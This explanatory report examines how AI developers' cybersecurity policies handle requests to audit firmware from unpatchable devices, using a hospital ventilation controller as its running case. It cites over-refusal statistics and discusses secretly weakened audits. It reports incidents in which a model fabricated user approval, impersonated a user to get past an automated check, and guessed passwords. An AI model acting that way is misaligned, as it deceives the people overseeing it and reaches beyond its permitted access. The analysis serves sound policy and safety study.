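If Claude declines all or part of a request, it should say so. It need not give its reasons, but it should not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. This honesty creates a problem if Claude declines only after finding a serious flaw, because the refusal then reveals that the flaw exists. Claude could avoid this by deciding before it analyzes the system, but it would then know less about the danger.

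OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values. One of them, minimizing harm, means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If it is known that a device will never get a patch, years of exposure are a foreseeable consequence of revealing a flaw in it. Another value, honesty, includes being truthful about what the model does, which presumably covers disclosing that it has left something out.

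Since August 2025, OpenAI's approach to dual-use requests has been to train its models, starting with GPT-5, to aim for the most helpful answer within safety limits instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework and might be planning a holiday display or building a bomb.

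Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that under the revised document, the model should ask for clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives. With the hospital's firmware, a model could ask who owns the controller, though an attacker could easily lie. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. He also notes that the five values often conflict. Here, being faithful to the engineer's intentions may increase the risk to other hospitals.

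### Does any rule depend on whether a flaw can be fixed?

Neither company has a separate access rule for systems that cannot be patched. Both sort requests by who the user is, what the user has permission to test and what kind of work it is, and both list "patching" as a permitted activity. An engineer with an abandoned controller would fill in the same form and get the same access as an engineer with a supported one.

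This makes practical sense because a company can check a passport or a business registration once and apply the result to thousands of requests. But two units of the same product may differ in whether a flaw can be fixed, as with Mitsubishi Electric's controllers.

A hospital can authorize tests only on its own equipment, but a flaw in that equipment also exposes everyone else who has the same model. A patch can eventually protect those other owners if the product is still supported, but otherwise the hospital's permission does nothing for them. Authorization is therefore a weaker safeguard for unpatchable systems than for ordinary software, even though the same rules apply to both.

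The nearest precedent for a stricter rule comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses in cryptography that parts of the internet rely on. Programmers cannot fix these weaknesses like coding mistakes because the mathematics itself is weak. The remedy is to move to newer methods based on different mathematics. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

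They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Developers are therefore evidently willing to restrict models based on what the user wants to attack.

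The comparison with old controllers is limited, because owners who can update their systems can move off the affected cryptography, and the US government is urging them to do so quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and a period of secrecy gives others time to do the same. Secrecy about a ventilation controller's weakness helps in this way only if somebody is replacing the controllers. The statement will matter more directly to old devices that use the affected cryptography and cannot be updated, since they will keep the weakness until their owners scrap them.

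The safeguards also target new attacks, and the companies have not said that their models will stop analyzing cryptography. They argue that testing models for this ability and finding weaknesses early give defenders time to act.

A day earlier, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had supported careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she objected to slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument with approval.

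The argument also applies to old controllers, because somebody else may still find a flaw that one model declines to look for. The evidence on rediscovery supports this. Goldwasser's other main point is that people gain confidence in cryptography when it withstands attacks and changes in response to them. An abandoned controller cannot change, so research may show its owner what to protect but will not make the controller itself stronger.

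### Where the hospital engineer fits

Anthropic's October wording about a user's "own source code" fits this case poorly because the engineer has compiled firmware, and the hospital owns the controller but did not write its software. Neither version of Anthropic's list mentions firmware.

OpenAI has been a little clearer. In May 2026 it listed binary reverse engineering among the tasks it would refuse less often for verified defenders. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* describes this as analyzing compiled software without its source code, which is what the engineer needs to do. The current summary of Daybreak Blue doesn't mention reverse engineering, but it does include malware analysis, which often involves the same work.

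The engineer probably needs Anthropic's Defense Access tier. It covers confirming flaws, the fourth rung of the ladder, and the hospital doesn't need the exploit development that the next tier adds. The two-day target for a decision is shorter than most hospital purchases take. But an administrator of the hospital's account has to apply, and the hospital has to meet the sign-in and key requirements. A large hospital's IT department could probably do this fairly easily. A small hospital may not have such an account, and its only engineer may spend most of the week on other work, such as maintaining boilers.

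The engineer could try applying alone, with a government photo ID. Anthropic's examples of individual applicants are independent researchers, open-source maintainers and people who hunt for flaws in return for rewards, so the company might tell an employee to apply through the hospital. Individuals can also apply for Daybreak Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, none of which requires an IT department.

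Hiring a security firm may suit a small hospital better. Anthropic lets an approved firm's staff use Claude on a client's behalf if the firm gets separate approval for the service. The client never uses the model and receives a finished report that the staff have reviewed. The hospital needs no account, and the firm may also be able to write the firewall rule, but the hospital has to find the money. OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak approval doesn't cover work for customers, and the company directs firms that do this work to a separate partner program.

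Under OpenAI's rule, the stranger who downloaded the firmware needs explicit permission to test a controller they neither own nor operate, and its maker is no longer around to give permission. But the stranger could become an owner by buying a used controller. An attacker who did this, with a genuine passport and no record, might then pass the identity check, though the company would have their real name. The attacker would have the same access as the engineer, and any flaw the model found in the used controller would probably be in the hospital's too.

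## What could a model do besides refuse or help in full?

Besides refusing or auditing the controller's firmware in full, a model can give the hospital engineer a partial answer to "What is wrong with this?" and openly withhold the rest. Ideally it would withhold only what an attacker needs and the engineer doesn't. This is hard with an old controller, because both need much the same information.

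### Refusing and giving a reason

A refusal denies an attacker everything this model could have found. The engineer gets no analysis either, but still knows that nobody has checked the controller. If the model explains that it searches firmware for flaws only for approved organizations, the engineer can ask the hospital to apply for approval.

When a model declines a request, the reason it gives has to be true. Anthropic has published an example in which one of its models offered to draw a person skiing using keyboard characters, but claimed it could not draw pictures at all when asked for a "demonic half-starved zombie puppy". An engineer who got a similar excuse about compiled firmware might give up on AI models altogether, even though the hospital only needed an approval.

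Models also refuse legitimate requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from an American college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or gave only generic help on 12.2% of them, and on 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities. Those models are now well out of date, but *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many defenders were still running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

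### Protective advice without an audit

A model can decline to look for flaws but give general protective advice, such as how to isolate the controller. An attacker learns almost nothing from this, because the advice applies to nearly any old device and is already public. The hospital loses only the protections that depend on knowing the flaw, and it may not need those if the fans can run without a network connection.

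The advice may also be too general to use. A model that hasn't examined the firmware cannot list the services this controller runs or the commands it accepts, and the engineer needs both lists to set up a firewall.

Models may refuse to give protective advice even when a rule allows it. In the student competition, the models refused requests for system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack, more often than any other kind. They refused 43.8% of these requests, almost twice the rate for assessing vulnerabilities. Campbell and colleagues think the models reacted to how closely a request resembled a harmful one. Defenders have to use attackers' vocabulary, and the models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

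### Naming weak areas

The model could go a step further and name suspect parts of the firmware, or the types of flaw common in controllers of this age. For example, it might warn that the settings page looks badly protected without identifying a particular mistake. OpenAI (2025) prescribed a similar approach to information with both harmful and legitimate uses in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which directed the model to give neutral facts and leave out detailed steps.

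The engineer could then decide whether to keep the settings page, but could not write a good rule for filtering its traffic. An attacker would still have to find the actual mistake, but would have a much smaller area to search.

A user may ask about the settings page, then its password check, then one function inside that check. An engineer would naturally ask the same questions, so they don't show who is asking. Unless the model keeps track of what it has already revealed, it ends up locating the flaw one small answer at a time.

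The warning may also be wrong. Researchers could not confirm most of the candidates in Forescout's search, even though the system had examined the code in some detail. A hospital that acts on an unchecked warning could switch off a useful service that was never in danger.

### Locating flaws without proving them

A model can also point to the exact mistake and explain why the code fails, without providing a proof of concept. This gives the engineer most of what they need to build a filter, but not a harmless message to test it with or a demonstration for anyone who doubts that the danger is real.

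How much this hinders an attacker depends on whether another AI can supply the missing proof of concept. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 898 known flaws for testing whether AI can build exploits, provides some evidence. Each test starts from an input that triggers the flaw, which is roughly a proof of concept. Some flaws came with only a description, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the missing inputs and then checked them by hand. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have since reached about the level of Opus 4.6 at security tasks, so an attacker who knows where a flaw is could quite possibly get a proof of concept from one of them. The researchers had the programs' source code, though, which makes the job easier than working from compiled firmware.

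Turning a proof of concept into a full exploit was much harder. The models had two hours for each flaw, with their safeguards and the software's standard defenses turned off. Claude Mythos Preview built exploits for 157 of the 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 for 120, Opus 4.6 for 15, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 for four. In May 2026, then, a frontier model could deny attackers much more by withholding exploits, which they could not easily get elsewhere, than by withholding only the proof of concept. The frontier models' advantage at building exploits has since shrunk, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 coming close to Mythos Preview in a later comparison.

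Success in *ExploitGym* meant running the attacker's own code on targets such as the Linux kernel and part of the Chrome browser. Someone who wants to stop a hospital's fans may only need to crash their controller. The invented controller, for example, crashes when it receives a device name longer than 64 characters. A message that demonstrates the crash is already an attack, and anyone who knows about the limit can write one without an AI.

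Withholding the proof of concept achieves very little for a simple flaw like this. It makes more sense for a complicated flaw, where the triggering message is hard to construct. But the engineer would have the same difficulty, and would have to install the filter without testing it.

### A full audit, for verified users or for everyone

A developer can reserve the full audit for users it has approved and have the model give everyone else one of the lesser answers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how models' willingness to complete advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login, varied with access. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, and 2.0% with the lower tier of approval. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the higher tier, completed 95.0%.

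The hospital can manage without most of what those requests cover. The lower tier already allowed users to search for flaws. OpenAI also tested how well models find flaws and write them up, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Sol, the less permissive model, might therefore be better for an engineer who wants a clear explanation of what is wrong with the controller.

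The main drawback for the owner is the work of getting approved. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards on its standard service "can also block legitimate defensive work", so an owner without approval may get less help than the rules allow.

Verification fails if an approved user is dishonest or if someone steals an approved account. OpenAI's monitoring and its requirement for physical security keys should reduce both risks, but neither would stop a finding from leaking out of an honest hospital.

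Giving the full audit to anyone who asks requires no paperwork from owners, but attackers can get the same audit. With enough requests, some answers are nearly certain to reach them, so the policy looks reasonable mainly for flaws that a downloadable model would find anyway. However, nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has looked for it.

### Asking first, and passing the finding on

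Before giving any of these answers, the model can ask whether the user owns the controller and whether it is isolated from other networks. It can also suggest reporting what it finds to a disclosure coordinator such as CERT/CC.

The model can usefully ask any user whether the controller is isolated, because its reply to the answer can help an engineer without helping an attacker. If the controller is already disconnected, the engineer can spend the time on a different device. If it isn't, the model can start with advice on disconnecting it.

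Asking about ownership helps less, because it stops only attackers who are unwilling to lie, and an honest answer may count against the engineer. In the student competition, the models refused 21.8% of requests in which the student mentioned being authorized and 11.6% of the others. Part of that gap may exist because students mentioned authorization mainly in their most sensitive requests. The mention itself also seems to have caused some refusals, since the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers reworded those requests to remove it. Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers so often pretend to be authorized that models may have learned to treat the statement as a trick. Developers may have corrected this since 2024, but until they show that they have, a model that asks who owns the controller might be more likely to refuse once the engineer answers.

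In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models never to decide whether to refuse by asking users to clarify their intent. Models could still ask for details that would improve the answer, which would cover the question about isolation. The October 2026 revision apparently relaxes this rule, since Mowshowitz reports that it has models ask for clarification as needed.

Referring the user to a coordinator is meant to protect the other buildings that have the same controller. It doesn't hinder an attacker, who can ignore the suggestion, and it takes some of the engineer's time. It also depends on the model locating the flaw first, because an engineer who knows only that the settings page looks weak has little to report.

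Referral works best when somebody can still repair the product. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. They reported both to Google, which issued a fix for one of them, a high-severity flaw. For an abandoned controller, a coordinator can only issue a warning, which attackers may also read. The model should explain this so the engineer can protect the hospital's controller before the warning comes out.

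### Why a secretly weakened audit is worse than a refusal

A model could also present an audit as complete while leaving out the serious flaws. This is tempting because it would not alert an attacker that a flaw exists, as refusing after finding one would.

Users might also prefer a partial answer to a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated responses that ranged from a flat refusal to full help. Deliberately vague or incomplete responses that never admitted to holding anything back cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The researchers call this "partial compliance", but they also describe it as creating "an illusion of compliance". A partial answer in the sense used here is different because it is open about what is missing.

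The participants immediately rated answers to everyday questions, such as a request for classic jokes, and did not have to rely on those answers afterwards. A vague reply about jokes does no harm, but the engineer will make decisions based on the audit.

If a model secretly leaves the most serious flaws out of its audit of a hospital's old controller, the engineer will believe that the controller has passed. The hospital may then leave it on the main network and spend the replacement money on something else. If the model had refused, the engineer would have known that nobody had checked the controller and could have isolated it as a precaution. If the engineer is using audits like this to choose which of thirty old devices to replace, the ones with the most serious flaws will look safer than they are.

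A false clean report is more likely to fool an engineer than the attacker it is meant for. An attacker has good reason to try a second model when the first finds nothing, whereas an engineer with a clean report has little reason to pay for another check. If it became known that a model produced false clean reports, owners could no longer trust any clean report from it, even for equipment that had no serious flaws.

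The same harm can happen by accident. Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent working alone may run into a refusal partway through a job and still report the job as complete. A hospital that has an agent check its devices overnight would need a list of any checks the agent did not complete.

OpenAI's 2025 rules were mostly similar. They ranked a good answer above a refusal, and a refusal above misleading the user by omission. But they made an exception for dangerous information that even a refusal would confirm, and told the model to respond as if it did not know. OpenAI's example was a user trying to find out whether certain chemicals combine into a weapon. It expected such cases to be extremely rare and to come mostly from people trying to trick the model. It would be a mistake to extend the exception to audits, because an engineer who asks whether a controller is safe is asking an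 ordinary question and will act on the answer.

A model can protect the same information honestly by stating what it has and hasn't checked. It might explain which services the controller runs and add that it has not looked for flaws in them. Omissions are harder for users to notice than refusals, so these statements become more important as developers train models to give partial answers where they used to refuse, which is the aim of OpenAI's safe-completion training.

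### Linder and colleagues' five-part framework

A developer still has to decide which requests should get which response. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by its technical content and ignoring the purpose the user gives. Most of them work at the testing firm Irregular, and Britain's AI Security Institute paid for part of the work.

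Their main example shows how unreliable a user's stated purpose can be. The user supplies login details for a company's cloud storage and asks the model to find files with names like "password", download them and delete the last 24 hours of activity logs. Three frontier models refused when the request had an introduction that was apparently openly malicious, but complied when it had a different one. Refusing someone who announces a crime is sensible, but these models would have helped any thief who didn't state their intent.

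Security experts rated the substance of the request, which was the same in both versions. They judged that the model would do the main work of stealing the files, that the potential harm was moderate, and that legitimate users would rarely need this. A developer could reasonably refuse both versions on those grounds.

The framework uses five ratings. I assigned the ratings in the last column because Linder and colleagues did not rate a request like the hospital engineer's. I assumed that the model would locate flaws but not write an exploit.

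| Dimension | What it measures | Engineer's request (author's rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Minimal |
| Offensive Risk | How likely and how severe the resulting harm is | Medium if the controller can be patched, high if it cannot |
| Technical Complexity | How much security expertise the answer demonstrates | Practitioner (about 3 to 10 years' experience) |
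| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Moderate |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users make such requests | Quite uncommon |

The contribution rating follows a published example from Linder and colleagues, who rate a scan of private code for common flaws as minimal because the attacker would still have to do most of the work. The rating rises to meaningful if the user also wants an exploit, and to the top level if the model must then find targets and run the exploit against them. In an old controller, using a flaw may take little more work than finding it, so another reader could fairly choose meaningful even without an exploit.

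Benefit is rated moderate, the framework's level for answers that deal with one narrow flaw or a few related attacks. Frequency is the least certain rating because checking an organization's own software is quite common, but few people upload firmware from a company that has closed.

A missing patch matters to the Offensive Risk rating, which runs from negligible to catastrophic and depends partly on how reversible the harm is. At the lowest level, people can undo the harm with little effort. At medium, recovery takes months and is only partial. At high, the harm is difficult to reverse and some of it is permanent. The rating also depends on how far an attack could spread and whether it could physically endanger people.

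Linder and colleagues mean the reversibility of the harm, not of the flaw. If an attacker stops the hospital's fans, staff may restart them within minutes. But if nobody can fix the controller, the attacker can stop the fans again next week, and can do the same in every other building with the same controller. It seems fair to count those repeated attacks as part of the harm, which is why the table gives a higher rating when no patch is possible. On this reading, developers don't need a special category for unpatchable systems, because the scale already accounts for permanence.

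Permanence could still fail to affect the rating. An assessor only has to match some of the descriptions for a level, and might choose medium because the attack is easy to detect. Linder and colleagues suggest that a later version could split Offensive Risk into components, including reversibility.

Whether to answer depends on the developer's policy, not on the ratings alone. Linder and colleagues give three sample policies without recommending any. One of their published examples has the same ratings as the patchable controller in the table. The user in that example wants a network monitor to stop raising alarms about traffic to certain addresses. The most permissive policy allows this request, and the other two call for refusal. The three policies would presumably apply to the engineer's request in the same way, and a rating of high would give a developer more reason to refuse.

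The strictest sample policy refuses anything above low risk, and Linder and colleagues accept that it would block many useful defensive requests. The policy would probably still allow protective advice. By this author's ratings, advice on isolating the controller contributes almost nothing to an attack, carries little risk and has a significant benefit, because isolation blocks many attacks at once. A model that offered this advice before any audit would do well on both the risk and benefit sides of the framework.

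The framework has practical problems. Experts sometimes disagree about a rating, and a developer would need software to assign ratings automatically. The framework also treats each request separately, so an attacker can divide a job into small pieces that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues therefore consider it necessary but not sufficient, and also want developers to look for patterns across requests.

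Judging content alone also gives the stranger's request the same ratings as the engineer's. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) instead tests whether a model adjusts its help to the user's purpose, using benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. That approach would not separate these two users either, because both send the same five words and give no purpose. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their ratings with identity checks, so that a developer could apply a permissive policy to a verified hospital and a stricter one to an anonymous user.

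## Can a model recognize an unpatchable system and its rightful owner?

The hospital engineer's request deserves a high risk rating only if nobody can patch the ventilation controller, and a permissive policy makes sense only if the hospital owns the controller. A model can follow a conditional rule like this only if it can find out whether the conditions hold. Here it would have to learn from a firmware file and five words that the maker has closed and that the user works for the hospital.

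### What firmware reveals about patches

Firmware usually contains some readable text, from which a model can often pick out the product name, version number, build date and component names. Knowing the device can help a good deal in judging a request. Linder and colleagues compared two nearly identical requests about making a program start automatically, one on a Cisco network device and one on Windows. They rated the Cisco request as riskier, partly because such devices are worse at detecting intruders, and thought legitimate users would make it less often. A rule can reasonably depend on the kind of system if the request or the file identifies it.

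A model cannot tell from code alone whether a flaw will ever be fixed, because that depends on what a company is willing and able to do. The code's age is the nearest clue, but a poor one. The EDK II flaw was 18 years old and the oldest EPICS flaw more than 31, yet both have fixes. A model that treated old code as unpatchable would have refused to look for either. Even a controller built last year may be unpatchable because its maker has since gone out of business.

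A model may not be able to tell whether a system can be patched even from its exact version number. With Mitsubishi Electric's controllers, for example, a model would need the company's notice to know which firmware versions can take the fix.

Some of this knowledge comes from training, but it goes out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives June 2026 as the models' knowledge cutoff. The card was published on September 1, when the models already lacked at least two months of support announcements.

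Support can also come back. Microsoft patched Windows XP after ending support for it, and Siemens could still decide to patch its building devices. Another company may buy a defunct maker's product line, or sell fixes for a product that its maker has dropped. Two hospitals could then have identical controllers, but only the hospital that pays for extended support could patch its own.

### The same code in a dead product and a live one

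Manufacturers build devices partly from components that other people wrote, such as the shared networking software in Forescout's study. The same component may be in both the hospital's abandoned controller and a product that still gets updates, so a flaw in it may be patchable in one device but not the other.

Suppose the flaw that stops the fans is in a small web server that another manufacturer uses in a heating unit it still supports. If the model won't examine the controller's firmware because the controller is no longer supported, the heating unit's maker doesn't hear of the flaw and its customers wait longer for a fix. The flaws in Kieback&Peter's products affected both supported and unsupported controllers. A researcher with only an unsupported controller could have found flaws that the company was able to fix in the supported ones.

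The refusal also doesn't reliably protect the old controller. An attacker could ask about the heating unit instead, and a rule based on patchability would let the model answer because that product is supported. Once the heating unit's maker issued a patch, an attacker could also learn of the flaw from it. For shared code, the rule mostly stops people who have only the old copy, such as the hospital engineer.

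A defender of refusal can fairly reply that the abandoned controllers would be better off if nobody found the flaw in either copy. Whether finding it does more good than harm overall depends on how many supported and abandoned devices use the web server. It probably does if the server is in 50,000 supported heating units and 1,000 abandoned controllers, but it may not if those numbers are reversed. A model can't determine either number from one file. The good also depends on somebody reporting the flaw to the web server's maintainer, which an engineer worried about one building may not think to do. Suggesting a report is therefore more useful for shared code than for code that exists only in an abandoned product.

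### What a web search could settle

A model that can search the web can tell much more easily whether a system can still be patched. It can look for the maker's support page, a CISA warning, or news that the company has closed, and check whether a component's developers have released anything recently. For a product like the ScadaFlex II, where CISA reported that the maker was closing, one search might be enough.

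A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. A small manufacturer's website may have disappeared because the company closed, changed its name, or was bought. The "unsupported-when-assigned" tag in the public catalog of flaws also leaves out many old devices.

Some facts will not be online, such as whether this hospital has an extended support contract, whether a regulator would approve the update, or whether the installed unit is an early one that cannot take it. The engineer may know, so the model can ask. But if the model helps only with supported products, an attacker will claim that the controller is supported, while an engineer who truthfully explains that the maker has closed will be refused.

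### The student defenders

Researchers have studied ownership more than patchability, mainly through the student competition that Campbell and colleagues analyzed. All 2,390 requests came from people with permission to do the work, so Campbell and colleagues count every refusal as a mistake.

The overall refusal rate of 12.2% hides large differences between the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, 6.6%. The rate also varied widely by task:

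| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests that mentioned authorization almost twice as often as other requests. They refused 50.0% of requests that both mentioned authorization and used attackers' vocabulary, compared with 28.7% of requests that used the vocabulary alone. The 50.0% figure is uncertain because it rests on roughly five refusals. The published rates imply that only about 135 of the 2,390 requests mentioned authorization, and that about ten of those also used the vocabulary.

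Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Predictions based only on whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorization scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to have reacted much more to the general subject of a request than to any statement about permission.

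These rates warrant caution. All three models date from 2024. Each conversation was a single message, so a student couldn't answer a refusal with more detail, as the hospital engineer could. The study detected refusals by searching the responses for set phrases, such as "could be used for", so it could count a full answer with a warning as a refusal. When three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the phrase search had flagged 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds. If the same correction held for the whole set, the overall rate would be about 8.5%, but this is only a rough guide because the hand-checked sample contained a much higher share of refusals than the full set.

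Some of the refusals were also defensible. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train teammates for a competition. Llama declined, then gave an outline after the researchers reworded the request to remove any mention of the competition. Rewording lowered the refusal rate across all the requests that mentioned authorization, but the researchers don't report resending the original wording. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models sometimes comply when a user repeats a request, so part of the drop may be chance.

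### Refusals in 2026

In Anthropic's own tests, its newer models refuse permitted security work much less often. Anthropic gives its models 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, and 61 that break its rules, such as writing malware. Each model works as a coding agent and gets every request ten times. The results below come from the September system card and, for the two Haiku models, from summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

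| Model | Helped with permitted requests | Refused malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.9% | 84.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 66.6% |

Haiku 5.5 did better than Haiku 4.5 in both columns, so a developer can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, though this doesn't always happen. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more permitted ones.

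There were only 61 permitted requests, so the small differences in the table mean little. Mythos 5.1's 98.4% is about ten failures in 610 attempts, which could all come from one request that it refused every time. Anthropic also wrote the requests, which are probably tidier than what students type during an attack.

A bigger problem is that these tests leave out the filters used with deployed models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three sources of refusal: a filter that stops the request before or during the answer, the model's own reply, and a filter that checks the finished answer. On a set of harmless requests designed to look harmful, a filter blocked Opus 5 on 17.4% and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the filter. These were general requests, so the figures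 don't measure refusal rates for security work, but they suggest that a model's own willingness to help can be a poor guide to whether the user gets help.

The same study found that searching for set phrases, as Campbell and colleagues did, can overestimate or underestimate refusals. For GPT-5 mini, the phrase search gave a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from AI judges that read the answers, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

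The testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused almost 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin, so its filters may block requests that are not clearly safe. Fable 5.1's filters block less defensive coding work than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. When the filters flag a request, most interfaces switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so some users get a weaker answer instead of none.

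OpenAI has published less that bears on this. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but gives no figures. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company has acknowledged its limits on Astra will also stop some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

### Source code as a stand-in for ownership

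Anthropic's filters use access to source code as a rough stand-in for ownership. Since July 2026, starting with Opus 5, Anthropic has let all users look for flaws in source code but blocked them from doing so in compiled software. It reasons that defenders usually have the source code, whereas attackers often have only the compiled version. In its September system card, Anthropic kept this division for Fable 5.1 and conceded that some people have innocent reasons to look for flaws in compiled software.

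This works fairly well for a company checking its own program, but badly for old equipment. A hospital that buys a ventilation controller gets compiled firmware, and once the maker has closed, there may be nobody to ask for the source. The source of any open-source components in the controller is public, though, so an attacker can have those parts examined. The filters could therefore block the hospital's engineer from having the firmware analyzed while letting an attacker search some of the code inside it.

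Without approval from Anthropic, the engineer may get a refusal unrelated to whether the controller can be patched. Many owners of unpatchable devices probably face the same problem, since they rarely have source code either. For them, the filter already works much like a rule against analyzing legacy systems, although Anthropic adopted it for a different reason.

### Why saying "it's ours" proves little

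The engineer could add a sentence saying that the hospital owns the controller, but so could an attacker. Linder and colleagues' example of the same job introduced in two ways shows how easily such wording can sway a model.

A claim of permission can even be a reason for slightly more suspicion. Suppose, as before, that one asker in a hundred is an attacker. Suppose also that 60% of attackers claim permission because they expect it to help, while 30% of honest users do, because most don't think to mention it. Then about 2% of the people who claim permission are attackers, twice the share among all users. But a model that refused everyone who made the claim would turn away about 50 honest people for each attacker.

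Models can also trust a claim of permission too much, and some current ones do. In about 4,100 simulated sessions that tested many behaviors, Anthropic examined whether its models treat a claim of permission they cannot check as proven, and then do things they would otherwise decline. Mythos 5.1 did this more than Opus 5 and about as much as Mythos 5. The result doesn't contradict Campbell and colleagues, because they studied permitted work and Anthropic studied harmful actions. It suggests that developers haven't yet taught models how much weight to give such a claim.

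A claim of ownership may be false even when the user is honest, because AI agents now pass instructions to one another. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and made up a quotation from the user giving it. In another case, an agent refused to post a code review because a message from another agent did not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent with an instruction written as though the user had typed it, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. Attempts to get around restrictions were rare, at under 0.01% of the monitored output, but an agent asked to audit a controller may still be reading another model's account of who owns it.

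### What a verified account leaves open

Developers offer account checks because an identity document is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt. The result of a check can also make a model stricter. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

But a check on the account doesn't establish who owns a particular file. Suppose the hospital has approval, and a maintenance contractor emails its engineer the firmware of a controller from a clinic across town. The engineer uploads it to compare with the hospital's own. The account is genuine and the engineer means no harm, but the clinic has not agreed to the analysis. A consultant with a dozen clients could make the same mistake by opening the wrong folder. The model could ask whose device it is, but again it could not check the answer.

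Proof that the user has the device would help only a little in establishing who owns it. A photograph of the controller's serial number might show that someone has been in the plant room, but cleaners, tenants and former employees have been there too.

An approved user may also be dangerous. In one of Linder and colleagues' sample requests, a user asks a model to update a hospital's backup power system. Most of the request reads like routine maintenance, but the update would also delay emergency power unless the user's account is still active in the staff directory. If the hospital dismissed that employee, its backup power would start late. A real employee with a verified account could send this request, and only its content would reveal the danger.

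Agents add another difficulty because they can move from a system the user owns to one the user doesn't. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen but gave them no password. Every production Claude model it tested tried to guess the login details in every run. Anthropic had noticed during training that some exercises rewarded this behavior, and it has temporarily removed the faulty ones from future training. An agent that behaves the same way while checking the hospital's old controllers might reach a login page for the maintenance contractor's equipment and start guessing the password.

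## How could a conditional rule be trained and tested?

Suppose a web search shows that the ventilation controller's maker has closed, and an account check confirms that the user works for the hospital. The model still has to act on these facts, because a conditional rule works only if the model's answer changes with the circumstances. Developers have published several methods for getting a model to follow a written policy. They did not design these methods for a rule about missing patches, but some could implement such a rule more easily than others.

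### Teaching a model the text of a rule

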